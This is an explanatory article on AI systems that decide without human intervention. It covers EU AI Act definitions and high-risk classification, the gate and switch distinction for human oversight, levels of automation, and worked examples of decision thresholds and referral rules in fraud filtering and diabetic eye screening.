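# Standalone AI Systems That Make Decisions Without Human Intervention

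## What "standalone" and "without human intervention" mean

An AI system is standalone if an organisation uses it as a product in its own right, not as part of another product. It makes decisions without human intervention if those decisions take effect without anyone having to act. One example is a card-fraud filter that declines a payment while the customer is at the till. Filters that delete social media posts and lending systems that approve small loans within seconds can work the same way. Organisations use such systems when cases arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for staff to handle individually. However, a mistake can affect a customer before anyone at the organisation has seen it.

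"Standalone" and "without human intervention" describe two largely unrelated properties. A standalone system is supplied to its user as a product of its own. A system operates without human intervention if no person steps in between its receiving an input and its decision taking effect. Many standalone systems do nothing until a person approves, and software built into cars makes some of the fastest decisions that no human approves.

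### The system, its provider and its deployer

Much of the legal vocabulary comes from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments.

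The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary automation. A bank might program its computers to decline every foreign payment above 2,000 euros. That rule runs without human involvement, but it doesn't meet the definition because the Act excludes software that only executes rules people wrote. The definition does cover a filter that has learned from past transactions labelled as fraud or not fraud. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give this kind of fraud detection as an example. The distinction is not always this clear, since the guidelines also count early medical expert systems as AI, although these drew conclusions from knowledge that specialists had encoded by hand. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

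A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. If a software company sells a fraud filter to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer; a bank that builds a filter for its own use is both. A cardholder whose payment fails is neither, although the decision affects them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size. It did not change the definitions of "AI system", "provider" and "deployer".

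### Standalone use, use as a component, and autonomy

The Act does not define "standalone". The closest it comes is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, an AI system can serve "on a stand-alone basis or as a component of a product", and a component can be embedded or non-embedded. An embedded component is physically inside the product, like the software that triggers a car's emergency brake. A non-embedded component serves the product's function from outside it. For example, a security camera might send its pictures to recognition software on a remote server, and that software would still be a component of the camera. A standalone system, then, is one that a provider supplies and a deployer uses in its own right, not to serve the function of another product. The distinction matters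 legally because product components can become "high-risk" under the Act by one route and standalone uses by another.

The same recital explains "varying levels of autonomy" to mean that an AI system has "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. On the European Commission's reading, this excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that does nothing until somebody types in the data still qualifies if it then produces an output that no human specified exactly. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, defining it as how far a system can learn or act without human involvement once humans have delegated the task. A tool that ranks job applicants and then waits for a recruiter therefore has autonomy in the legal sense, so a product's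 classification as an AI system does not show that it can reject applicants by itself.

Engineers sometimes use "autonomous" in yet another sense, to describe how much a system works out for itself. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) defines an automated system as one that follows rigid rules, and an autonomous system as one that can formulate several courses of action and select one to reach its objective. An AI agent that devises its own plan for rearranging a warehouse is autonomous in this sense even if it must wait for a manager's approval before moving anything. The bank's 2,000-euro rule is only automated, even though it declines payments without anyone's approval, because it follows a fixed rule.

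The two properties in the title of the subject can now go on separate axes.

| | A person must act before the decision takes effect | The decision takes effect by default |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone system | A CV-ranking tool whose list a recruiter must act on | A card-fraud system that blocks payments itself |
| Component of another product | A car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms | Automatic emergency braking |

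Either property can change without the other. Suppose a vendor sells its fraud filter to shops as a separate service, and later builds the same filter into a payment terminal. The filter moves from the top row to the bottom row but still declines the same payments. Or suppose the vendor changes nothing, but a deployer alters a setting so that the filter only marks suspicious payments and an analyst has to block them. The filter then moves from the right-hand column to the left, although the vendor is still selling the same product.

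Decisions in the right-hand column are unattended, meaning they take effect by default without a human having to act. "Decision" here means any output that settles what happens next, including one that directly triggers a physical action such as braking.

### Gates and switches

People usually describe the columns in terms of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". But they use "in the loop" for very different arrangements, from an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels to a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing this spatial description with a causal one.

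On their definition, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, so it stops until the person acts. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. "By default" refers to the path that events follow when nobody outside the primary process intervenes.

A gate is a person who has to act after the input is supplied and before the decision takes effect. The customer who taps the card is not a gate, even though the process depends on the tap, because the tap supplies the input.

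Two cases test the definition. In the first, an official has to sign every decision and signs hundreds a day without reading them. Baum and Laux still class the official as a gate, "however routine" the endorsement, because no decision would go out without the signature. Whether such an official catches any mistakes is an empirical question, and the answer is often discouraging. In the second case, a supervisor watches the decisions and could stop any of them, but lets them all through. This supervisor is a switch. The watching did not affect the decisions that went out, but it still has some value because the supervisor would have resisted a bad one.

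A decision can therefore be unattended and still have a supervisor. The right-hand column of the table includes both systems with a human on the loop and systems where nobody can step in, a large difference in practice. Single cases are also poor evidence of whether a system has a gate, because when a supervisor intervenes, the outcome depends on a human just as it would under a gate. An organisation that shows an auditor ten decisions its staff corrected has shown that staff can intervene, but to establish a gate it would have to show that the decisions nobody touched never took effect.

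The test applies to each decision separately, so the answer may vary within one product. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, which makes the driver a gate for that decision. The car reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver overrides it, so for rerouting the driver is a switch. In an emergency, it brakes too quickly for the driver to act as either.

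The CV-ranking tool has a similar split. A recruiter must act before anyone gets an interview, so the tool belongs in the left-hand column for invitations. But if 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, the other 370 people lose their chance because of the ranking, without any human action. The tool therefore belongs in the right-hand column for most rejections, unless someone has to look at the low-ranked applications before they lapse.

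### Before, during and after

A switch is useful only if someone can reach it in time. Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a person on the loop can correct a system.

In anticipatory correction, people set limits on what the system may do before it operates, such as the largest payment that a fraud filter may block or the kinds of account it may not touch. In the car, someone adjusts the distance or sensitivity at which emergency braking triggers, perhaps within a range that the law prescribes. Every design choice constrains later behaviour, but Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory correction from engineering in general by three features together. It happens while the provider's system is already in service, it is aimed at a particular deployment, and people can revise it in light of how the system behaves, so a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as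 design.

"Before operation" therefore means before the deployer's own period of use. The provider's period runs from first deployment until the system's retirement. During that time, the deployer configures the system, runs it and inspects the results, usually many times.

Synchronous correction takes place during operation, as when an operator watches a dashboard and can step in at once. It is synchronous because it can come before the particular decision takes effect, however many minutes or days that takes. Baum and Laux therefore include periodic review when it happens before release, and give the example of decisions that go out only after someone has reviewed the batch. This example fits poorly with their own test, because if the batch cannot go out until the review is complete, the reviewer is a gate. The reviewer would be a switch only if the batch went out at a set time whether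 or not anyone had reviewed it.

Asynchronous correction comes after the decision. Someone reads the daily log or runs a weekly audit, finds a pattern of errors, and adjusts the parameters or has the system retrained. This improves future decisions but does not undo the effects of past ones. Refunding a wronged customer, for example, is a separate task.

Of the three, only synchronous correction can change the outcome of the current case. Asynchronous and anticipatory correction act on the process that produces the cases. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory limits to matter more as AI agents spread, because an agent may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for anybody to react to single actions. Emergency braking already happens within half a second, too fast for anyone to supervise, so people can control it only through its settings and later inspection.

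### The ten levels, and the step from five to six

Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines long before the AI Act. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, in particular their manipulator arms and sensors, and introduced a scale that describes automation by degree rather than as present or absent. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) contains the version that later writers mostly cite. The right-hand column below applies the gate-and-switch test to each level.

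| Level | What the system does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
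| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it determines that this is necessary | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts without any human involvement | The action goes ahead |

Parasuraman and his co-authors assigned a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a high level for one and a low level for another. The CV-ranking tool, for example, may do all of the analysis but send none of the invitations. Whether a system's decisions are unattended depends on its levels for choosing and carrying out the action.

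Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the other eight, although all nine appear to shift authority slightly from the human to the machine. Their reason is that level 5 requires a human's approval before the machine acts, whereas level 6 only gives the human a limited time to veto. The table supports them, since its right-hand column changes only at this step. If the supervisor is asleep, overworked or on holiday, a level 5 process halts, while a level 6 process carries out every decision.

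Suppose a system proposes 10,000 account closures a day and a team can examine 500. If the team must approve each closure and does its job properly, at most 500 accounts close and the other 9,500 proposals pile up. If the team instead has a window in which to veto closures, every account closes except those it decides to save among the 500 it examines, and nobody looks at the other 9,500. The size of the staff limits the number of decisions under an approval requirement, but only the number of decisions that get checked under a veto window. With a veto window, the organisation can therefore increase its volume tenfold without hiring anyone, which accounts for most of the commercial appeal and most of the worry.

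Level 6 is the last level at which a person is guaranteed a chance to stop a particular action before it happens. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all, and can use that notice only to correct it after the fact. Level 6 can amount to level 7 if the veto window is too short, as when a person has two seconds to object to an account closure.

Baum and Laux think a well-prepared supervisor with real power to intervene may do more good than a gate where the approver clicks through everything. The human's position determines what happens when that person is absent, but not how carefully they pay attention when present. Some engineering guidance is stricter than either arrangement. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, advises that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option for tasks with greater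 uncertainty and risk. This is level 4, where the human both chooses the action and carries it out.

### Products that vendors call autonomous

Product labels do not reliably reflect these distinctions. A company can truthfully advertise an "autonomous" agent because the agent plans and prepares a whole task, even if a person must click to approve the last step. *Human intervention and review*, a help page from Magical, which sells AI agents for office work, describes human involvement as something the customer configures. Under "Supervised Autonomy", the agent acts immediately and a human reviews its logged decisions within a set period. The page recommends this for tasks where mistakes are recoverable and can wait up to 24 hours to be caught, such as reordering supplies. "Human-in-the-Loop" is a separate setting. Yet the instructions for supervised autonomy tell the customer to insert a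 checkpoint command immediately before the agent would complete the action. If the agent waits there for a person, the customer has set up approval before the action, even though the setting's description promises review afterward.

Under EU law, the "intended purpose" of an AI system includes what the provider states in promotional and sales materials, according to the European Commission's text of the definitions. A brochure can therefore help establish what a system is for, but not whether its decisions wait for human approval. This is partly because the provider may not know, since a deployer can add an approval step to a product that has none, or switch one off.

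The practical test is to trace one decision from input to effect in the organisation that uses the system and see what happens if nobody acts. The answer often depends on a configuration setting, such as the rule for expired approval requests. If an unanswered request expires after 48 hours with no action taken, the system still needs a person's approval. If the request is approved automatically, people only have 48 hours to veto the decision, however the button on the screen is labelled.

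Taking no action can also cause harm. Suppose a welfare office uses a system that can recommend payments, but an official must release the money. If unreleased claims expire after 90 days, a claim that no official opens is in effect refused without human intervention.

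## How the law separates standalone systems from parts of products

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a standalone system usually falls into that category under different rules from a component. Providers may sell high-risk systems, but they must first manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation and declare that it meets the Act's requirements, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Deployers have fewer duties, which include assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

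The European Union's *Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems* sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers AI that falls under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, while Article 6(2) covers AI with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

Article 6 leaves much open, and the fullest official reading of it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing the Act's deadline of 2 February. In January, a senior official had said that the guidance needed more time to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. The public consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version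 by 20 November 2026, the date of Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The classification guidelines are not binding, like the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

### Products and safety components

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a product that an Annex I law regulates, or a safety component of one. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules before it goes on sale. Annex I includes EU laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, machinery, cars and aircraft.

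Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows official technical standards. The European Commission believes AI in such a product can still be high-risk, because the choice of procedure does not change the danger. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's amending law of July 2026, does not require an outside check because of high-risk status alone, but the standards the manufacturer follows must now also cover the AI Act's requirements.

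An AI system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would be dangerous. Camera software that halts an industrial robot when a person enters the robot's cell has a safety purpose. Software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently does not, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. The European Commission contrasts the gas appliance software with software that plans heating around a household's habits, whose failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

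Article 6(1) applies whether or not the AI system reaches the market independently of the product, so it can cover a software update, an add-on or a remote service. The robot-stopping software would still be a safety component of the machine if a specialist company sold it separately.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of those requirements take effect only once lawmakers write them into the sector's own rules. The software that triggers a car's emergency brake can therefore be a high-risk AI system even though most of the Act does not apply to it directly.

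The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, had called such proposals "very dangerous" because existing product laws lack AI-specific safeguards. The European Union partly addressed this objection by requiring the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028.

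### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III is organised by use, whatever kind of product the AI system is. The European Commission's draft sets out its eight areas, here with some of the uses in each:

- Biometrics: identifying people remotely, or recognising their emotions.
- Critical infrastructure: road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- Education and vocational training: deciding admissions or evaluating what students have learned.
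- Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment: recruiting people and managing them at work.
- Essential private services, and essential public services and benefits: welfare eligibility, credit scores, and the pricing of life and health insurance.
- Law enforcement: evaluating evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.
- Migration, asylum and border control: examining visa and asylum applications.
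- Administration of justice and democratic processes: assisting judges, or influencing how people vote.

An AI system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses that Annex III lists, and the wording of those entries can put the boundary in surprising places. A lending system that approves small loans within seconds is high-risk if it evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, but a system that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets and financial statements, is not. The entry on creditworthiness also has an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a card-fraud filter that declines payments without human review normally falls outside the high-risk rules.

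The provider's stated purpose determines whether a system has a listed use. The European Commission says that a disclaimer in the terms of service, such as "not for recruitment", fails if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Under the draft, a general-purpose assistant can be high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

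A customer can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. According to Data Protection Report, an employer that uses a general-purpose AI tool to build an agent for sifting CVs can become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the employer has never developed software.

### Why "stand-alone" is a misleading label

Lawyers often call Annex III systems "standalone" and Annex I systems "embedded". The shorthand comes from Recital 52 in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which describes "stand-alone AI systems" as high-risk systems "other than those that are safety components of products, or that are themselves products". The final phrase excludes some software that most people would call standalone.

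Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. The program runs on ordinary computers and is not part of another product, but EU law regulates such diagnostic software as a medical device, so the program is itself a product. If it needs a third-party assessment, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) and not "stand-alone" in the sense of Recital 52.

The US Food and Drug Administration uses the term "software as a medical device" for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. The X-ray program qualifies, but the software that controls an infusion pump does not, because it is part of the pump. Recital 52 instead depends on whether product-safety law covers the software, so the X-ray program can be separate software in the United States and still not be "stand-alone" in the EU.

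A company that misreads the term could make expensive mistakes, such as preparing for the Annex III deadline when the later Annex I deadline applies, or planning to use the Article 6(3) exemptions, which are open only to Annex III systems.

The European Commission does not use "stand-alone" consistently either. It describes Annex III systems as "stand-alone" in one part of its draft, but in another it writes that AI systems that are themselves regulated products "can include stand-alone AI systems", which Recital 52 rules out. The second passage is correct in the everyday sense of the word, since the X-ray program does stand alone.

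"Standalone" is also an inaccurate label for Annex III systems because some of them are components. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, among high-risk uses. A system can also qualify under both annexes. If the relevant product law is in Section A, the European Union's amendment requires the provider to follow that law's assessment procedure. "Annex III system" is therefore a clearer name for the legal category.

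### What a human in the process changes

Adding human review does not take a system out of Annex III. The European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant", and a tool for ranking job applicants has the same purpose whether it rejects people itself or a recruiter makes the decision. Article 14 requires human oversight for systems that are already classified as high-risk.

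Because a person's approval is not enough to exempt a system, a provider cannot escape the rules by adding a button for someone to click. The drawback is that the classification does not take into account how carefully people review the system's output. A recruiter who reads every application in full and one who accepts every ranking can be using the same high-risk system.

Human involvement can still matter indirectly, through the exemptions in Article 6(3). These are for Annex III systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and a system needs to meet only one of four conditions:

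- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
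- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines.

The person's role can help a provider show that one of these descriptions fits. If the benefits official assesses the claim and the software only supplies general references, this is evidence that the software's task is preparatory. If the software recommends refusing this particular claim, its task is no longer preparatory, even though the official still makes the final decision. The European Commission draws a similar line for procedural tasks. Filing visa documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" can be procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" involves a judgement about the case.

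None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health or reliability. Hiring tools and credit-scoring systems usually do this, so the four conditions will seldom exempt them. Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market, and they must also register the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

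### A hiring tool in three modules

A provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that work together, such as the three modules of a recruitment suite. The first module puts CVs into a common format, the second scores the applicants, and the third books interviews with those who score above a threshold. The system rejects the rest.

| Module | If an employer uses it alone | If it is part of the suite |
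|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs to a common format and removes duplicates | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Part of one high-risk system |
| Scores each applicant's suitability for the job | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles people | Part of one high-risk system |
| Books interviews from a list it receives | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Part of one high-risk system |

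The right-hand column is based on the European Commission's position that several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The CV converter loses its exemption because its output is used to produce the score. Selling the modules under separate contracts would make no difference if the vendor intends customers to connect them. Replacing them with a team of AI agents that pass work to one another wouldn't either, because the same principle covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft's employment section the same way, saying that analysis and filtering form a single high-risk continuum if software analyses applications in a way that may restrict access to jobs.

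If the vendor instead sells the CV converter by itself, to employers whose recruiters read every converted CV, it could reasonably claim the exemption for procedural tasks, because the converter neither scores nor hides applicants. But if an employer connects the converter to its own scoring agent, the employer may become the provider of the combined system. Under the European Union's amendment, when someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the company has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

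The vendor might also add a fourth module that compares recruiters' decisions with earlier ones and flags inconsistencies. This module could qualify for the exemption on decision patterns if it examines completed assessments and leaves any correction to a proper human review. However, a similar tool in a European Commission example does not qualify, because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This is profiling, even though it targets the employer's staff rather than the applicants.

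### The new dates and the reasons for them

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards and guidance were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. Without them,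 it would have to work out for itself what counts as enough testing or documentation, and might get it wrong.

Critics also cite lobbying as a cause of the delay. Soares reports an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, in which business groups accounted for 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16%. Those figures are evidence of unequal access, but they don't establish that lobbying caused the delay, and the missed deadlines are enough to explain at least some of it. The new dates will not move automatically if the remaining standards are late again.

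### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption by "type and model", so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring suite in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The Act's bans on certain AI practices still apply, as do other laws, including data protection law.

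Lagodinsky called the rule "a loophole" when he spoke to Soares in April 2026, before the amendment became law. He worried that companies would rush systems to market before the deadline, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, citing hiring as an example, warned that a system on the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its provider substantially alters it.

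The original Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. The delay moved that cut-off, giving companies another 16 months to bring exempt Annex III systems to market and another two years for Annex I systems. Data Protection Report notes that compiling technical documentation is harder once development is over, which is a practical reason to exempt older products. That reason is less convincing for a product launched in late 2027, more than three years after the Act became law, when companies already know the requirements.

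Caroli is right about what the text allows. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on how long vendors can leave their designs unchanged. A company selling hiring software may want to replace the underlying AI model long before 2030, and a change that large could bring the product under the rules. A simple scoring model that still works well could stay in use for many years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes, but systems intended only for private employers have no such deadline.

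## How an unattended system turns an input into an action

Automated systems with very different uses reach their decisions in much the same way. A system receives an input and checks whether it is usable. It then computes a score, usually an estimate of how likely something is, and compares it with a threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another. Next it either chooses an action or makes a referral, which hands the case to a person to decide. Software or staff carry out the action, and the system keeps a record.

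IDx-DR, for example, is a medical product that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a condition in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels and can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker has since renamed it LumineticsCore, according to Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR)*.

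### One eye examination, from camera to record

The input is four photographs, two of each eye, which a member of staff takes at a primary care clinic. Software on the clinic's computer sends them to the maker's servers. Whether the system can analyse the photographs depends heavily on who takes them. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, followed a medical student who was learning to take the pictures at a German diabetes hospital. IDx-DR could not analyse 46.9% of the student's images on the first day, but it could analyse all of them by the fourth. After a 196-day break, the failure rate was 18.8%.

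A separate algorithm then checks the focus, colour balance and exposure, and whether the right part of the retina is in the frame. If the images fail, the operator makes up to three attempts, widens the patient's pupils with eye drops, and makes up to three more, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). If nothing works, the system outputs "insufficient quality".

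Treating a missing result as a good one is dangerous. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients whose images stayed unusable had the disease. The FDA therefore tells clinics to send such patients to an eye specialist, according to its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018).

IDx-DR uses several detectors, each trained to find one kind of damage, such as haemorrhages or fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into the score. A detector can miss a small haemorrhage or classify a harmless reflection as a deposit.

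The maker fixed the threshold in advance. The system reports that a patient above it has "more than mild" retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, and that a patient below it should come back in 12 months. Doctors call the first output a referral, but here it counts as a "yes" because the system has decided the case. A person has to decide the case only when the output is "insufficient quality". None of the three outputs marks a borderline case, so a patient just under the threshold gets the same answer as one with a healthy retina.

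After a "yes", someone has to make an appointment and the patient has to keep it, and the specialist will then discover any false alarm. A "no" requires no further action, so nobody checks it, and a false negative may stay hidden until the next screening.

Finally, the maker's server logs each transaction. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the FDA cleared an update in 2022 that also shows clinics which version of the analysis software produced a result. Without the version number, it is hard to tell later which patients a faulty release affected. Even a complete log of outputs doesn't show who had the disease unless the clinic adds the specialist's findings.

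### Setting the threshold from the cost of mistakes

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose a card-fraud filter estimates the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. Letting a fraudulent payment through (a false negative) costs 100 euros, and blocking a genuine one (a false positive) costs 10.

If the filter lets the payment through, the expected cost is 100*p*. If it blocks the payment, the expected cost is 10(1 − *p*), because the block is a mistake only when the payment is genuine. Blocking is at least as cheap when 10(1 − *p*) ≤ 100*p*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 10/110, or about 0.09. In general, the system should answer "yes" when:

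*p* ≥ false-positive cost ÷ (false-positive cost + false-negative cost)

The filter should therefore block some payments that are nearly ten times as likely to be genuine as fraudulent. Whether that is reasonable depends on whose costs the bank counts, because the formula cannot correct for a cost the bank leaves out. If a failed payment also costs the customer 40 euros in trouble and embarrassment, the full cost of a false positive is 50 euros and the threshold rises to 50/150, or about 0.33.

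The harm from an error also depends on what happens afterwards. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* evaluates another algorithm, DAIRET, which found only 59.5% of patients with any retinopathy. Mild cases do not threaten sight immediately, and the missed patients stay in an annual screening programme that can catch the disease if it progresses. Low harm from missed cases can justify a high threshold, although the study did not measure what happened to the patients DAIRET missed.

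Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, gave a public set of retinal photographs to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that is now badly out of date. At first it detected 57% of the patients with diabetic eye disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 87% of those without it (its specificity). The researchers then chose a threshold that would keep sensitivity reliably above 80%. Sensitivity rose to 88% and specificity fell to 63%, but the model's ability to tell healthy eyes from diseased ones did not change.

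### Adding referral

Suppose it costs 4 euros to have an analyst review a payment, and the analyst is always right. Under Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, the system refers a payment to the analyst when the review costs less than the expected cost of the better automatic action.

Automatically letting a payment through costs more than 4 euros on average when 100*p* > 4, which means *p* is above 0.04. Automatically blocking it costs more than 4 euros on average when 10(1 − *p*) > 4, which means *p* is below 0.6. The filter should therefore let payments through when *p* is below 0.04, block them when *p* is above 0.6, and refer those in between.

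| Probability of fraud | Expected cost of letting it through | Expected cost of blocking it | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | €2.00 | €9.80 | €4.00 | Let it through |
| 0.07 | €7.00 | €9.30 | €4.00 | Refer |
| 0.30 | €30.00 | €7.00 | €4.00 | Refer |
| 0.80 | €80.00 | €2.00 | €4.00 | Block |

The single threshold of 0.09 no longer applies, and that value now falls in the middle of the referral range. A review saves the most there because the expected cost of the better automatic action is at its highest, about 9.09 euros. If a review cost more than that, the bank should never refer anything.

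The rule does not limit the number of referrals. If 3,000 payments a day fall between 0.04 and 0.6 and the analysts can examine 500, the bank should send them the 500 with the largest expected saving. The saving shrinks much faster below 0.09 than above it, so a review saves only 1 euro at 0.05 but still saves 3 euros at 0.30. The bank also has to decide what happens to the other 2,500, and to any payment still waiting at the end of the analysts' working day.

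IDx-DR refers patients only when their photographs are unusable, but some eye-screening systems also refer uncertain diagnoses. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that detects swelling at the centre of the retina. In a real screening programme, the system flagged uncertain cases for specialists and had sensitivity and specificity above 90%.

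### Why the scores have to be calibrated

These calculations work only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 4% of the payments with a score of 0.04 really are fraudulent. If 8% of the payments with a score of 0.03 are fraudulent, the filter will let through all the payments with that score at an expected cost of 8 euros each, when a referral would have cost 4.

A model can be badly calibrated and still rank cases perfectly. If a programming error halved every score, the payments would stay in the same order, but one with a true fraud probability of 0.06 would score 0.03 and escape review. Tests that measure only ranking would not reveal the error. Calibration can also look good on average when the filter underestimates fraud in foreign payments and overestimates it in domestic ones.

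Developers usually correct miscalibrated scores by comparing them with the observed rates in cases not used for training and adjusting them to match. Alternatively, a developer can pick a threshold that gives the required sensitivity on such cases, as Hunt and his co-authors did. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but it doesn't show that the threshold properly balances the harms of false positives and false negatives.

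### Learning when to refer

Chow's rule takes the cost of a referral as given, but that cost depends partly on how often the analyst makes mistakes. If the analyst overlooks one fraud in ten, a referral costs 4 + 10*p* euros on average, and the range of *p* in which it is worthwhile shrinks from 0.04–0.6 to about 0.044–0.3. Above 0.3, blocking the payment is cheaper than referring it to an analyst who might mistakenly approve it.

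*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) distinguishes "learning to reject", which follows Chow and ignores the human expert's performance, from "learning to defer", which takes it into account. In learning to defer, the system should refer a case to the expert if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for referring it.

The two approaches can give different results for cases on which the model is equally uncertain. A lending system might be as uncertain about a self-employed applicant with complicated accounts as about a young applicant with no credit history. A loan officer who can read the accounts may do much better than the system on the first application, but no better than guessing on the second. Learning to reject treats both applications the same way, while a system that has learned from the officer's past decisions would refer only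 the first.

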